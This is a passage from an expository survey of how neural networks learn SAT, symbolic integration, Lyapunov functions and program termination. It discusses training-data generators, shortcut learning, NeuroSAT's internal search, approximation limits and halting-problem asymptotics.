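The theorem does not apply to labeling with a slow solver, because that takes more than polynomial time. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (Gal, Ascher and Haber, 2026) reports timings for random 3-SAT near the threshold. Producing one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula with the solver CaDiCaL took 9 milliseconds for 100 variables, half a second for 200 and 4 seconds for 250. At those rates, one processor would need about 19 hours at 100 variables, and almost a year at 250, to produce 15 million labeled formulas, the number the query networks trained on. For 500 variables, the paper extrapolates to roughly a day per pair.

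Data like these can include every 3-SAT formula up to a chosen size. A network trained on them must still extrapolate to larger formulas, and Yehuda and colleagues note that such networks have generalized poorly as problems grow.

A network can also learn without labels. In reinforcement learning, it proposes an answer and receives a reward if a checker accepts it. For SAT, checking a proposed assignment is fast for formulas of any size, and nobody needs to know beforehand whether the formula is satisfiable. But this only rewards solutions to satisfiable formulas. When the network answers "unsatisfiable", the checker can't verify the answer unless the network also supplies a proof, which may be too long to write down.

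### Integration, backwards and forwards

Symbolic integration means finding a formula whose derivative is a given formula. Differentiation follows a few fixed rules, but integration can require a long search, and often no answer exists in terms of the usual functions. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, notes that whether one exists is undecidable in principle.

In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained transformers on symbolic integration with three label generators. The forward generator integrates a random formula with SymPy, a computer algebra program, and discards the formula if SymPy fails. The backward generator differentiates a random formula and uses the derivative as the problem and the original formula as the answer. The third generator applies integration by parts to pairs of random functions, using integrals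 already in the collection to find new ones.

The table shows how often one of a model's 50 best guesses was correct:

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

A model that is nearly perfect on problems from the generator it was trained on can fail on most problems from another, even though the target is the same. Networks trained on logic puzzles from one of two samplers show a similar weakness. For integration, the lengths of the formulas explain part of the failure. Forward problems average 19 symbols and their answers 50, while backward problems average 70 and their answers 21. Lample and Charton conclude that a model trained on backward data learns that integration tends to shorten a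 formula. It fails on simple problems such as $x^5\sin x$, whose integral is much longer.

The source of the labels did not completely limit what the models could do. The model trained only on forward data found some integrals that SymPy could not, even though SymPy had supplied all its labels.

On 500 backward problems, the first guess of Lample and Charton's model was right 98.4% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the commercial program Mathematica with a 30-second limit. Davis calls this impressive but objects that the test favors the model. Backward problems are long formulas that happen to have short integrals, a special class that the makers of Mathematica had little reason to care about. The generators would also hardly ever produce problems that need simplifying first, such as

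$$\int \left(\sin^2(e^{e^x})+\cos^2(e^{e^x})\right)dx,$$

where the expression in brackets always equals 1 and the integral is simply x.

Davis also suspected that the model might rely on quirks in how the differentiation program writes its output. The derivative of f(g(h(x))) is a product of three factors, which a given program will probably always write in the same order. Nobody had tested whether the model could handle the other five orders. The model also answers every problem, even when there is no elementary integral and any answer is wrong. A small change to a backward problem will almost certainly produce such a case, where Mathematica would presumably stop without an answer or run out of time.

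*Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) adds that the training and test formulas from these generators are far too similar. It also questions whether training on data from all three removes the bias or just teaches the model each generator's patterns.

*Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) tested the model trained on all three generators with problems close to those it could solve. The model never failed on $k_1x$ or $k_1\ln(k_2x)$, where it only has to halve a coefficient or copy coefficients into a template. But on $kx^{42}$, with k up to 100, its first answer was wrong 45.5% of the time. It could integrate $26x^{42}$ but not $53x^{42}$. Asked to integrate the constant −33, it answered $x^2+x-(x+16)^2$, which simplifies to −31x − 256 instead of the correct −33x.

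The model had also not learned that the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. It could integrate $x^{209}$ and $x^{764}$ separately but not their sum. When Welleck and colleagues added two powers that it could integrate, its first answer was wrong 85% of the time, and with four powers it was almost always wrong. When allowed 50 answers, the model made no errors on $kx^{42}$ but still failed on 71% of the sums of two powers. On one family of simple problems, even when none of its 500 best answers was correct, it gave the first one a probability of 94% on average.

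Mixing the generators nearly closed the gap between the test sets, but the resulting model still did not follow basic rules of calculus. Welleck and colleagues suggest that random formulas include too few examples of any one type of problem to exclude more complicated rules that fit equally well.

### Lyapunov functions

Backward generation has worked better on a problem that mathematicians have no general method for. A dynamical system is a set of equations for how quickly each of several quantities changes. It is stable if, whenever it starts close enough to its resting point, it stays close forever. Aleksandr Lyapunov showed in 1892 that one can prove stability by finding a function V that behaves like energy. V must be zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, grow without limit far away, and never increase as the system moves. If f(x) is the list of rates of change at x,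 the last condition is

$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)\le 0,$$

where the gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest.

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, choose a random V and build a system around it. The simplest choice is f = −∇V, which moves straight downhill, but then a network could recover V just by integrating f. They therefore rescale the downhill motion by random nonnegative factors and add random motion at right angles to the gradient, which does not change V. For example, $V=x^2+y^2$ gives the downhill motion (−2x, −2y). Adding x times the sideways direction (−y, x) produces

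$$\dot x=-2x-xy,\qquad \dot y=-2y+x^2,$$

where the dots mean rates of change. V still falls, at a rate of $4(x^2+y^2)$. They also avoided a standard way of choosing sideways directions, because it would leave the length of ∇V visible in the equations and give the network a shortcut to V.

A transformer trained on a million backward systems, all made of polynomials, solved 99% of new ones. On a harder test, it solved 73% of random polynomial systems labeled by a conventional solver, with 50 guesses. Alfarano and colleagues argue that this score would have been close to zero if the network had only learned to reverse its generator. Networks trained on solver-labeled systems solved only 10% to 15% of the backward systems, possibly because their training sets were smaller.

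The transformer solved only 35% of a second solver-labeled set, whose answers were barrier functions, a weaker relative of Lyapunov functions that may be zero away from the resting point. Adding just 300 of these examples to the million in the training set raised the score to 89%, and the score on the first set rose from 73% to 83%. The network can hardly have learned much new mathematics from so few examples, but it may have learned what kind of answer the solver gives.

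The solver handles only small polynomial systems, so its test sets are also an easy subset. Alfarano and colleagues therefore tried random systems with no known answer. Their network found a valid function for 10.1% of polynomial systems with two to five equations, compared with 0.7% for the conventional solver and 2.1% for the best other neural tool. A network trained on both polynomial and non-polynomial systems succeeded on 12.7% of the non-polynomial ones, for which no algorithm is known. Separate programs checked each proposed function, so these successes do not depend on trusting the network. Nobody knows how many of the remaining systems are stable, so the number of functions the network missed is unknown.

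Backward data may matter less here than these figures suggest. A network trained only on 300,000 solver-labeled barrier functions solved 8.0% of the same polynomial systems. On systems with two or three equations, it solved 11.7%, while the network trained mainly on backward data solved 11.8%.

### Formulas built to match a benchmark

A well-known flaw of backward generation for SAT is that a network can find much of the solution by counting signs. Suppose one picks an assignment and then draws random three-literal clauses that it satisfies. Of the eight sign patterns on three variables, this excludes only the one that makes all three literals false. The other seven contain 12 true literals and 9 false ones, so each variable tends to appear with the sign that matches the chosen assignment.

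Gal and colleagues try to make such formulas resemble those in a benchmark, a standard collection of test problems. Their program copies the benchmark's clause lengths, how often different variables occur, and how many true literals each clause contains. To build an unsatisfiable formula, it starts with eight clauses that cover every combination of signs on three variables, then adds clauses matched to the benchmark. At 250 variables, this method is 438 times as fast as using the solver CaDiCaL.

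A network could tell the two kinds of formula apart by looking for the eight clauses, without learning anything general about satisfiability. NeuroSAT, a graph neural network, learned to detect small contradictions when its designers planted them in one of its two training sets. Random formulas almost never contain such a group of eight clauses, so a network using this rule would classify nearly every formula in the benchmark as satisfiable.

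Gal and colleagues tested their networks on the benchmark itself, so this shortcut could not raise their scores. After training on 10,000 generated formulas that matched the benchmark, their main network correctly classified 64.0% of 200 small benchmark formulas, where chance is 50%. When the generated formulas did not match the benchmark, accuracy stayed close to chance. Even with matched formulas and fully correct labels, the network scored only 14 percentage points above chance.

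They also added 40,000 generated formulas to the benchmark's own training set and measured the share of clauses that the network's proposed assignments satisfied. This share rose from 94.3% to 95.1% on satisfiable formulas with 10 to 40 variables, and from 94.2% to 95.1% on formulas with 40 to 200. A random assignment satisfies 87.5%. By their timings, CaDiCaL could have labeled 40,000 more random formulas of either size within about three hours, so they have not yet shown that the method helps on formulas too large for a solver to label.

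## What do networks learn from satisfiability?

In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a network called NeuroSAT to predict whether a formula is satisfiable. The training data labeled each formula only yes or no and contained no satisfying assignments. NeuroSAT still learned to find satisfying assignments for most satisfiable formulas of the size it trained on.

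### From a formula to a graph

NeuroSAT is a graph neural network, which represents an instance as a graph and repeatedly updates each node from its neighbors. Its graph has a node for every literal and a node for every clause. Lines connect each clause to the literals in it, and a second kind of line connects each variable to its negation. For example, the formula

$$(x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor y) \land (x \lor \lnot y)$$

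has four literal nodes and three clause nodes.

Each node carries a vector, here a list of 128 numbers. All literals start with the same vector and so do all clauses, which means that at first the only information is in the lines. A round of messages then has two steps:

$$c \leftarrow U_C\Big(c,\ \sum_{\ell\in c} M_L(\ell)\Big),\qquad \ell \leftarrow U_L\Big(\ell,\ \lnot\ell,\ \sum_{c\ni\ell} M_C(c)\Big).$$

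In the first step, each clause c adds up the messages from its literals and updates its vector. In the second, each literal ℓ updates its vector using the messages from its clauses and the vector of its negation. M and U are small learned networks shared across all nodes and rounds.

In the example, the three clauses still have identical vectors after the first step, because each has received two identical messages. In the second step, x receives messages from two clauses and ¬x from only one, so their vectors begin to differ. In the next round, the first clause's vector differs from the other two, because both of its literals appear in two clauses. Each step carries information one edge further along the graph.

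After the last round, another small network turns each literal's vector into a number, called its vote, and the average vote gives the answer. Since the same rules apply everywhere, a trained network can take a formula of any size and run for any number of rounds. Renaming the variables or reordering the clauses doesn't change the answer.

### Training pairs that differ in one literal

Selsam and colleagues designed their label generator to rule out shortcuts such as clause density. It adds random clauses one at a time, checking the formula with the solver MiniSat after each one, until the formula becomes unsatisfiable. At that point, every assignment that satisfies the earlier clauses makes all the literals in the last clause false. Negating any one of those literals makes the clause true under these assignments, so the formula is satisfiable again. The unsatisfiable and satisfiable versions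 form a training pair.

A pair with 40 variables has almost 200 clauses on average, and its two formulas differ in one literal out of about a thousand. Their clause densities are identical, so a rule based on density alone scores exactly 50%. An LSTM, a network that reads its input as a sequence, did no better, even on the formulas it trained on.

NeuroSAT trained on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, running for 26 rounds on each. It correctly classified 85% of new formulas with 40 variables, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones.

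### A search for a solution

When NeuroSAT correctly classifies a satisfiable formula, almost every literal spends several rounds voting weakly for "unsatisfiable". A few scattered literals start to vote the other way, and then all the literals suddenly switch to "satisfiable" with high confidence and stop changing. On formulas that the network classifies as unsatisfiable, this switch never happens, and the answer remains a weak "unsatisfiable".

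When the network switches its prediction to satisfiable, the literals' vectors separate into two clusters. Selsam and colleagues set the literals in one cluster to true and those in the other to false, then tried the reverse. One of the two assignments satisfied the formula in 70% of the satisfiable test cases, nearly as many as the 73% that the network called satisfiable. In *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (2024), Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota removed the votes from a similar network and classified formulas only by how clearly the vectors had separated, and accuracy stayed at 85%.

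NeuroSAT most likely searches for a satisfying assignment and answers "unsatisfiable" when it has not found one. Its low confidence in that answer is consistent with this explanation. Given 100 satisfiable and 100 unsatisfiable formulas, the network classifies 123 as unsatisfiable, of which 96 (78%) are correct, and 77 as satisfiable, of which 73 (95%) are correct. Training pushes the network's confidence in an answer toward the proportion of such answers that are correct, so an unsuccessful search should produce only moderate confidence.

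The explanation that NeuroSAT outputs "satisfiable" only after finding a solution does not fit perfectly, because the network also gives that output for 4% of unsatisfiable formulas. To confirm that a formula is satisfiable, one has to extract the assignment from the network and substitute it into the clauses.

No such check exists for the answer "unsatisfiable", and its reliability depends on what share of the formulas are satisfiable. If 90% were satisfiable and the network's error rates stayed the same, only 28% of the formulas it classified as unsatisfiable would actually be unsatisfiable.

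### The same architecture on other data

Selsam and colleagues also trained the same architecture on formulas with planted contradictions and called the result NeuroUNSAT. Every unsatisfiable formula in this training set contained one of three small groups of clauses, each contradictory on its own. One group encodes the requirement that two pigeons each sit in the only hole, which can hold just one. Each unsatisfiable formula was paired with a satisfiable one that contained the same group with one literal negated, which removes the contradiction.

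NeuroUNSAT classified its test set with 100% accuracy, and it voted "unsatisfiable" with high confidence, which NeuroSAT never does. The literals in the planted group formed their own cluster 98% of the time. Selsam and colleagues do not expect the network to recognize other contradictions because, as far as they can tell, it memorized three patterns.

In a third experiment, they trained the architecture to predict, for each literal, whether some satisfying assignment makes it true. The network made reasonable predictions within a few rounds, with errors in both directions and no sudden switch. So the same architecture learned three different procedures from three sets of labels. The network with the perfect score probably learned the least about satisfiability, since it has nothing to detect in a formula that contains none of the three patterns.

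### Formulas as geometry

NeuroSAT's weights do not directly show how it searches. Hůla and colleagues compared its behavior with two classical methods, one of which is semidefinite relaxation.

Write +1 for true and −1 for false. The clause x ∨ y fails only if both variables are −1, so the expression

$$1-\frac{(1-x)(1-y)}{4}$$

is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. Adding up these expressions gives the number of satisfied clauses. Finding the assignment that makes this number as large as possible is called MAX-SAT. It is NP-hard even with two literals per clause, although 2-SAT itself is in P.

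The relaxation replaces each variable with an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions, and adds one more arrow, t, to represent "true". Products of variables become inner products, which are 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. For the three-clause formula above, the total becomes

$$\frac{9+t\cdot x+t\cdot y+x\cdot y}{4}.$$

The total reaches its maximum of 3 when all three arrows point the same way. Both variables are then true, which is the formula's only solution. Adding the clause (¬x ∨ ¬y) cancels all the inner products, so the total is 3 for every arrangement of the arrows. Since no arrangement reaches 4, no assignment can satisfy all four clauses.

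A computer can solve the relaxed problem in polynomial time because the arrows can turn gradually instead of jumping between two values like the original variables. To convert the arrows back to true and false, the algorithm cuts the space in two with a random plane through the origin and sets a variable to true if its arrow is on the same side as t, and to false otherwise. When each clause has two literals, the resulting assignment satisfies on average at least 87.8% as many clauses as the best possible assignment.

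Hůla and colleagues ran a trained network on several hundred random formulas with two literals per clause and computed the relaxation's total from the literals' vectors after every round. The network does not represent t explicitly, so they estimated it by averaging the vectors of the literals that ended up true. The total rose, then leveled off somewhat below the value a conventional solver reached. When a solver continued from the network's final vectors, the gap closed in most cases. In the example they plotted, the angles to t changed the most, which suggests that their estimate of t caused part of the gap.

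This evidence shows a resemblance, but any successful search would end with a high total, because a satisfying assignment gives the highest total possible. A solver can also improve on many different starting points. When Hůla and colleagues trained a network on a version of the relaxation's objective instead of yes-or-no labels, it classified only about 73% of formulas correctly, compared with 85% for the network trained on labels. They acknowledge that it is still unknown exactly how the network adjusts its vectors.

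### Passing probabilities around

The second method, belief propagation, also sends messages between variables and clauses, but its messages are probabilities. It is meant to estimate, for each variable, the share of satisfying assignments in which that variable is true.

In the three-clause example, suppose that each variable starts with a 50% chance of being true. The clause x ∨ y holds with probability 1 if x is true and ½ if x is false. For ¬x ∨ y these probabilities are ½ and 1, and for x ∨ ¬y they are 1 and ½. Multiplying the probabilities across the three clauses gives ½ for x being true and ¼ for x being false, so after normalizing, the estimated probability that x is true is 2/3. The same calculation gives 2/3 for y.

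In the next round, each variable sends each clause a message that combines the messages from the other clauses. It leaves out the receiving clause's own message so that this isn't treated as new evidence. The first two clauses alone make y true with probability 0.8, so if x is false, x ∨ ¬y now holds with probability only 0.2. The products become ½ and 0.1, and the estimated probability that x is true rises to 5/6. The correct value is 1, because both variables are true in the only solution.

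Belief propagation is exact if the graph has no loops. Otherwise a message can return to its origin by another route, and the estimates may be wrong or never converge. The usual way to find an assignment is decimation, which fixes the variables with the most extreme estimates, simplifies the formula and runs belief propagation again.

Hůla and colleagues found that, across formulas, literals assigned "true" occupy one region of the vector space and those assigned "false" another. They treated the distances to the centers of these regions as probabilities and applied decimation. On satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, the share solved rose from 80% in a single run to 94% with 16 random starting points and one round of decimation. With 32 starting points and no decimation, it was 89%.

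NeuroSAT solved 85% of 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encoded small graph problems. Survey propagation, a relative of belief propagation that works very well on large random formulas, solved none of them on its own, so NeuroSAT does not simply reproduce a known method of this kind.

*NSNet* (2022) builds belief propagation directly into a network. If each message is a single number and the learned parts are set to certain simple functions, the network performs belief propagation exactly, and training can then improve on it. The training label for each variable is the share of satisfying assignments in which it is true, which a solver calculates by listing every satisfying assignment.

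The table shows how often rounding each variable's estimate to true or false immediately solved a satisfiable formula. Half of the test formulas had 10 to 40 variables, like the training formulas, and the other half had more, up to 200. The NeuroSAT results are for its architecture retrained with NSNet's labels.

| Method | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation | 26.2% | 34.3% | 21.3% |
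| NeuroSAT | 26.4% | 31.1% | 35.2% |
| NSNet | 35.4% | 41.9% | 43.0% |

Belief propagation gets worse after 100 rounds, probably because its estimates oscillate, but the learned versions continue to improve. With only ten rounds, however, plain belief propagation solved 6.6% of the larger formulas, compared with 3.6% for NeuroSAT and 9.8% for NSNet.

### The best possible guarantee

A graph network could in principle carry out a semidefinite relaxation exactly. The simplest case is Max-Cut, which means dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. The relaxation gives each node an arrow and scores each line higher the further apart the arrows at its two ends point. In a triangle, at most two of the three lines can run between the groups, but arrows at 120 degrees to one another score ¾ per line, or 2.25 in total, so the relaxation overestimates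 the best cut.

One way to solve the relaxation is to keep turning each arrow away from its neighbors:

$$v_i \leftarrow \text{normalize}\Big(v_i-\eta\sum_{j\in N(i)}v_j\Big),$$

where N(i) is the set of neighbors of node i, η is a small step size, and "normalize" rescales the arrow to length 1. Each update is a round of messages. Yau, Karalias and colleagues (2023), in *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?*, replaced the fixed rule with learned matrices and called the resulting network OptGNN. It needs no labels, because its loss is the relaxation's own objective.

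They prove that polynomial-size networks of this kind can solve the relaxation to any fixed precision for every maximum constraint satisfaction problem. The aim in these problems is to satisfy as many constraints as possible, and examples include Max-Cut and MAX-SAT.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but only for networks far too large to be practical. The number of layers in the bound grows as $\Phi^4/\varepsilon^4$, where Φ is roughly the size of the instance and ε is the permitted error. For a random 3-SAT formula with 100 variables near the threshold and ε = 0.1, this comes to about $10^{18}$ layers, ignoring constant factors. Yau and colleagues report competitive results from much smaller networks, which the guarantee does not cover.

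Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, and for many years it determined whether any efficient method could guarantee more than the relaxation. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. Under the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which almost all the constraints can hold at once from games in which almost none can. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra showed that if the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio than a certain semidefinite relaxation for any maximum constraint satisfaction problem.

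OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a formal version in Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that for many optimization problems it is therefore NP-hard to find an approximation even slightly better than the relaxation gives. He also quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who noted that OpenAI has direct proofs, which do not use the conjecture, for Max-Cut and all constraint satisfaction problems.

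The limit applies to learned methods as well as handwritten ones. If P ≠ NP and the Unique Games Conjecture holds, no amount of training can produce a polynomial-time method that always finds a cut with more than about 87.9% of the maximum number of lines. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a network can still beat the relaxation on the graphs people actually give it.

The proof changes little for MAX-SAT with exactly three literals per clause. Johan Håstad had already shown in the 1990s that guaranteeing more than 7/8 of the clauses is NP-hard even when the formula is satisfiable, and a random assignment satisfies 7/8 on average. The networks of Gal and colleagues satisfied more than 7/8 on their benchmark formulas, which were not worst-case formulas.

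### Larger and denser formulas

NeuroSAT solves more of the formulas larger than those in its training set when it runs for more rounds. On satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, it solved under 10% with the 26 rounds used in training and 25% with about four times as many. These formulas have $2^{160}$ times as many possible assignments as the largest ones in the training set, so solving a quarter of them is considerable generalization. More rounds would not be expected to help a classifier that relied on a few fixed statistics. But NeuroSAT still left three quarters of the formulas unsolved, while conventional solvers routinely handle practical formulas with millions of variables.

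Performance also falls as formulas become denser and their clauses longer. Skenderi (2025), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers*, attributes part of this to the shape of the graph. With each round, a node's vector has to summarize messages from many more nodes. If many of these messages have to pass through the same line in the graph, much of the information is lost, which is called oversquashing.

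Skenderi measures such bottlenecks by curvature, a number for each line that is strongly negative when the neighbors of its two ends have few other connections to each other. If the ends have $d_i$ and $d_j$ lines, both more than one, the curvature is at least

$$\frac{2}{d_i}+\frac{2}{d_j}-2,$$

and in large random formulas it is close to this value. In a formula with k literals per clause, every clause node has k lines. As the density rises, each literal appears in more and more clauses, and the curvature approaches 2/k − 2. This is −1.33 for 3-SAT and −1.5 for 4-SAT. At the densities where large random formulas stop being satisfiable, the formula gives averages of about −1.0 for 3-SAT and −1.4 for 4-SAT.

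Skenderi trained NeuroSAT to produce assignments and tested it on random formulas with 256 variables. As density rose, both curvature and the share of formulas solved fell. On 4-SAT, the network began to fail at densities well below the satisfiability threshold. The effects of curvature and density cannot be separated using random formulas of a fixed clause length, because the two change together.

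A better comparison uses formulas from *G4SATBench* (2023), a benchmark of artificial formulas. One family imitates industrial problems, in which groups of variables mostly share clauses with each other. These formulas have a density of 9.7, slightly higher than the 9.1 of the benchmark's random 4-SAT formulas. Their average curvature, calculated from Skenderi's figures, is about −0.65, compared with −1.08 for the 4-SAT formulas. NeuroSAT failed on 25% of the industrial-style formulas and 56% of the 4-SAT ones, so density alone cannot explain its errors.

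Skenderi reports a correlation of 0.98 across four families between the error rate and a score that combines density with the average and spread of the curvature. The correlation with density alone is 0.32. Four points are very few for a correlation, and three of the families have error rates between 25% and 31%, so the result depends mostly on the fourth, 4-SAT.

Skenderi tested the explanation directly by making the test formulas' graphs less negatively curved and rerunning the networks without retraining them. NeuroSAT's success rate rose from 69% to 82% on 3-SAT and from 44% to 69% on 4-SAT.

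This experiment is seriously flawed as evidence about curvature because changing the graph also changes the formula, as Skenderi acknowledges. A new line between a clause and a literal adds that literal to the clause, which gives the clause another way to be true. The printed version of the procedure only adds lines, although the main text also describes deleting some. If lines are only added, every solution of the old formula also solves the new one, and the new one may have many more solutions. The networks may have done better just because the formulas were easier.

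### From random formulas to puzzles

Selsam and colleagues also tested NeuroSAT, which had trained only on random formulas, on graph coloring and three other graph problems translated into SAT. Survey propagation failed on all 4,888 of these formulas. They had over two and a half times as many clauses as the 40-variable test formulas, and NeuroSAT ran for 512 rounds on each. The underlying graphs were small, averaging ten nodes, and the test left out unsatisfiable formulas.

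Hůla and colleagues tried a simplified version of NeuroSAT on satisfiable puzzles and circuit problems. It had trained on random formulas with at most 40 variables. The table shows the share it solved:

| Problem | Average number of variables | One starting point | 32 starting points | 16 starting points and decimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical circuits | 131 | 85.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 8 × 8 Latin squares | 134 | 56.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
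| 9 × 9 Latin squares | 197 | 47.5% | 96.0% | 100% |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 246 | 17.5% | 47.0% | 51.5% |

A Latin square is a Sudoku without the box rule. Adding that rule cut the success rate by about half, even though conventional solvers finish such puzzles in a fraction of a second. The gains from repeated attempts suggest that many single-run failures come from an unlucky start rather than from a problem the network can never solve.

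If all 32 attempts fail, the formula may still be satisfiable, and Hůla and colleagues state plainly that their method cannot certify unsatisfiability.

### Learned and classical methods

A network's score on an NP-hard problem means little without a simple method to compare it with. In 2022 Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber reported that a graph network, run on graphs with up to a million nodes, matched or outperformed existing solvers on problems such as maximum independent set, which is finding the largest group of nodes with no lines between them. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi objected that a simple greedy algorithm found larger sets on the same kind of graph and was about 10,000 times as fast on graphs with a million nodes. The greedy algorithm repeatedly picks a node with the fewest remaining neighbors and deletes those neighbors. Schuetz and colleagues replied that sparse random graphs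 favor greedy methods, that their own method was meant for many kinds of problem, and that improved networks gave much better results. They defended the general approach, but their original comparison had left out a simple method that did better.

A network may also learn a greedy preference of its own. *Learning-Based TSP-Solvers Tend to Be Overly Greedy* (Li and Zhang, 2025) studies networks that build a route for the traveling salesman problem one city at a time. Most of these networks train on cities scattered uniformly over a square. With 50 such cities, about 87% come directly before or after their nearest neighbor on the shortest route. Going to the nearest city is therefore a strong pattern in the training data, even though always doing so can produce a poor route.

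Li and Zhang tested one network on 10,000 random instances and counted a route as defective if it was more than 0.1% longer than the best one. Defects were generally more common on instances where fewer cities were next to their nearest neighbor. Several networks also did much worse on instances that Li and Zhang altered to weaken this pattern, and improved after further training on such instances. Li and Zhang point out that the limit Yehuda and colleagues proved for label generators also applies to this extra training data.

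A safer use of a network is to let it guide a conventional search. Local search, for example, starts from some assignment and changes one variable at a time. The NSNet experiments compared starting points for a local search program called Sparrow, which could try up to 100 assignments per formula. On satisfiable formulas with 40 to 200 variables, Sparrow solved 24.8% from its usual random start, 44.9% from NeuroSAT's suggestion and 51.0% from NSNet's. It solved 49.3% when the starting point came from belief propagation, a classical method that needs no training, so learning added less than two percentage points.

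Other teams have put networks inside solvers that search systematically and can also prove a formula unsatisfiable. Branching on a well-chosen variable can greatly shorten the search. Hůla and colleagues cite a 2020 system by Kurin and colleagues that learned to choose these variables for MiniSat and cut its iterations by a factor of two to three. They also cite NeuroComb, from 2021, which helped MiniSat solve more problems from that year's SAT competition.

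Fewer iterations do not always save time, because running a network can take much longer than choosing a branch by a simple rule. NSNet avoids most of this delay by running its network only once per formula. In a systematic solver, a bad suggestion slows the search but cannot make the answer wrong, since the solver still has to find a satisfying assignment or rule out every possibility.

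## What do networks learn from program termination?

Turing's theorem rules out a method that is right about every program, but it doesn't limit how often a method can be right. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) explains why with a simple construction. Any program that tests whether other programs halt fails on some instance, but one can add a line that recognizes this instance and gives the correct answer. This can be repeated forever, so every tester fails on infinitely many instances, though for each instance some tester gives the correct answer. A network's score therefore depends on how common its failures are among the programs it is tested on.

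### A test that settles almost all programs

On one common type of machine, a very simple test fails on almost nothing. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove this for Turing machines whose tape has a left end. (The result first appeared in 2006.)

Such a machine has a head that reads and writes zeros and ones on a row of cells. The head starts at the left end of the row, which continues forever to the right. The machine is always in one of n states, and its program is a table. For each state and each symbol under the head, the table gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state, which may be "halt". The table has 2n entries with 4(n + 1) possibilities each, so there are $(4(n+1))^{2n}$ programs with n states.

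The test runs the program until it halts, the head falls off the left end, or a state repeats, which takes at most n steps. If the program halts or the head falls off, the test settles the question (a fall counts as not halting). If a state repeats first, the test gives no answer. As n grows, the share of programs that the test settles approaches 100%. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) uses the term "almost decidable" for sets with this kind of property.

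The proof depends on how a random program behaves in its first few steps. If n is large, each of these steps almost certainly leads to a state that the machine has not used before. The table entries for that state have not yet affected the run, so half of the possible programs move left next and half move right. The head therefore moves like a random walk that starts at the end of the tape. It falls off at the first step in half of all programs, and within 100 steps in about 92% of large programs. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk eventually falls off with probability 1.

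So the test settles almost every program by noticing that it crashes, and it never has to analyze a loop. On a tape that is infinite in both directions the head has nowhere to fall, and the proof fails. Hamkins and Miasnikov leave open whether the theorem holds there. They can settle only about 13.5% of programs on such machines, namely those whose table never mentions the halt state. This share is the limit of

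$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^{2n},$$

which is $1/e^2$.

Valmari calls such cases "an anomaly stealing the result". He illustrates them with an invented language, SpaciousC++, which is C++ except that a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text is spaces. Every C++ program has an equivalent in this language, but almost all long programs in it halt immediately, so a tester can classify almost all of them correctly by counting spaces.

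Valmari proves a result in the other direction for ordinary C++ programs without comments, each paired with an input file. There is a constant c > 0 such that every tester that always answers "yes" or "no" is wrong, for infinitely many sizes, on at least a fraction c of the instances of that size. In his proof, c is roughly $256^{-L}$, where L is the length of one particular program. If that program had 1,000 characters, the guaranteed fraction of wrong answers would be less than one in $10^{2400}$, so a tester that was right 99.99% of the time would not contradict the theorem.

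A network can therefore predict halting with high accuracy, and it may need to learn very little to do so. A network trained on random machines with a one-ended tape could score nearly 100% by learning to detect an early crash. Programs that people write do not crash in this way, so experiments are needed to find out what a network can learn from them.

### Timeouts as labels

Alon and David (2022) describe an early trained system in *Using Graph Neural Networks for Program Termination*. They converted each program to its syntax tree, a graph with a node for every construct, such as a loop, a comparison or a variable. Graph neural networks then passed messages along the tree, averaged the vectors of all nodes and turned the average into a probability that the program terminates. One version also learned attention weights, which determine how much each neighbor's message counts.

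The classifiers had four message-passing layers, so each node received information from at most four steps away. A network like this can detect local patterns, such as a loop whose body sets a variable to a constant that keeps the loop's condition true, but it cannot follow a loop through thousands of iterations. In an example that Alon and David plotted, the highest attention weights were on the connections between loops and their conditions. All three loops in the program received high weights, although only one could run forever.

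Labeled programs are scarce, so Alon and David generated 950 C programs and 950 Python programs. They defined a nonterminating program as one that runs forever on at least one input. They ran each program on many generated inputs and labeled it nonterminating if any run reached a time limit.

When programs take inputs, testing them with a time limit can produce false "terminating" labels as well as false "nonterminating" ones. A program that loops forever only on the input 123,456,789 will probably be labeled "terminating", because the generated inputs are unlikely to include that number. A network that learned these labels perfectly would have learned to predict whether a program finishes within the time limit on typical inputs.

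The correct label can also depend on the programming language. One loop in Alon and David's example subtracts 2 from d as long as c is greater than d. With 32-bit integers, d eventually drops below the smallest value that 32 bits can store and wraps around to a large positive one, which normally ends the loop, though this may take up to about two billion rounds. Python's integers have no smallest value, so the same loop never ends in Python.

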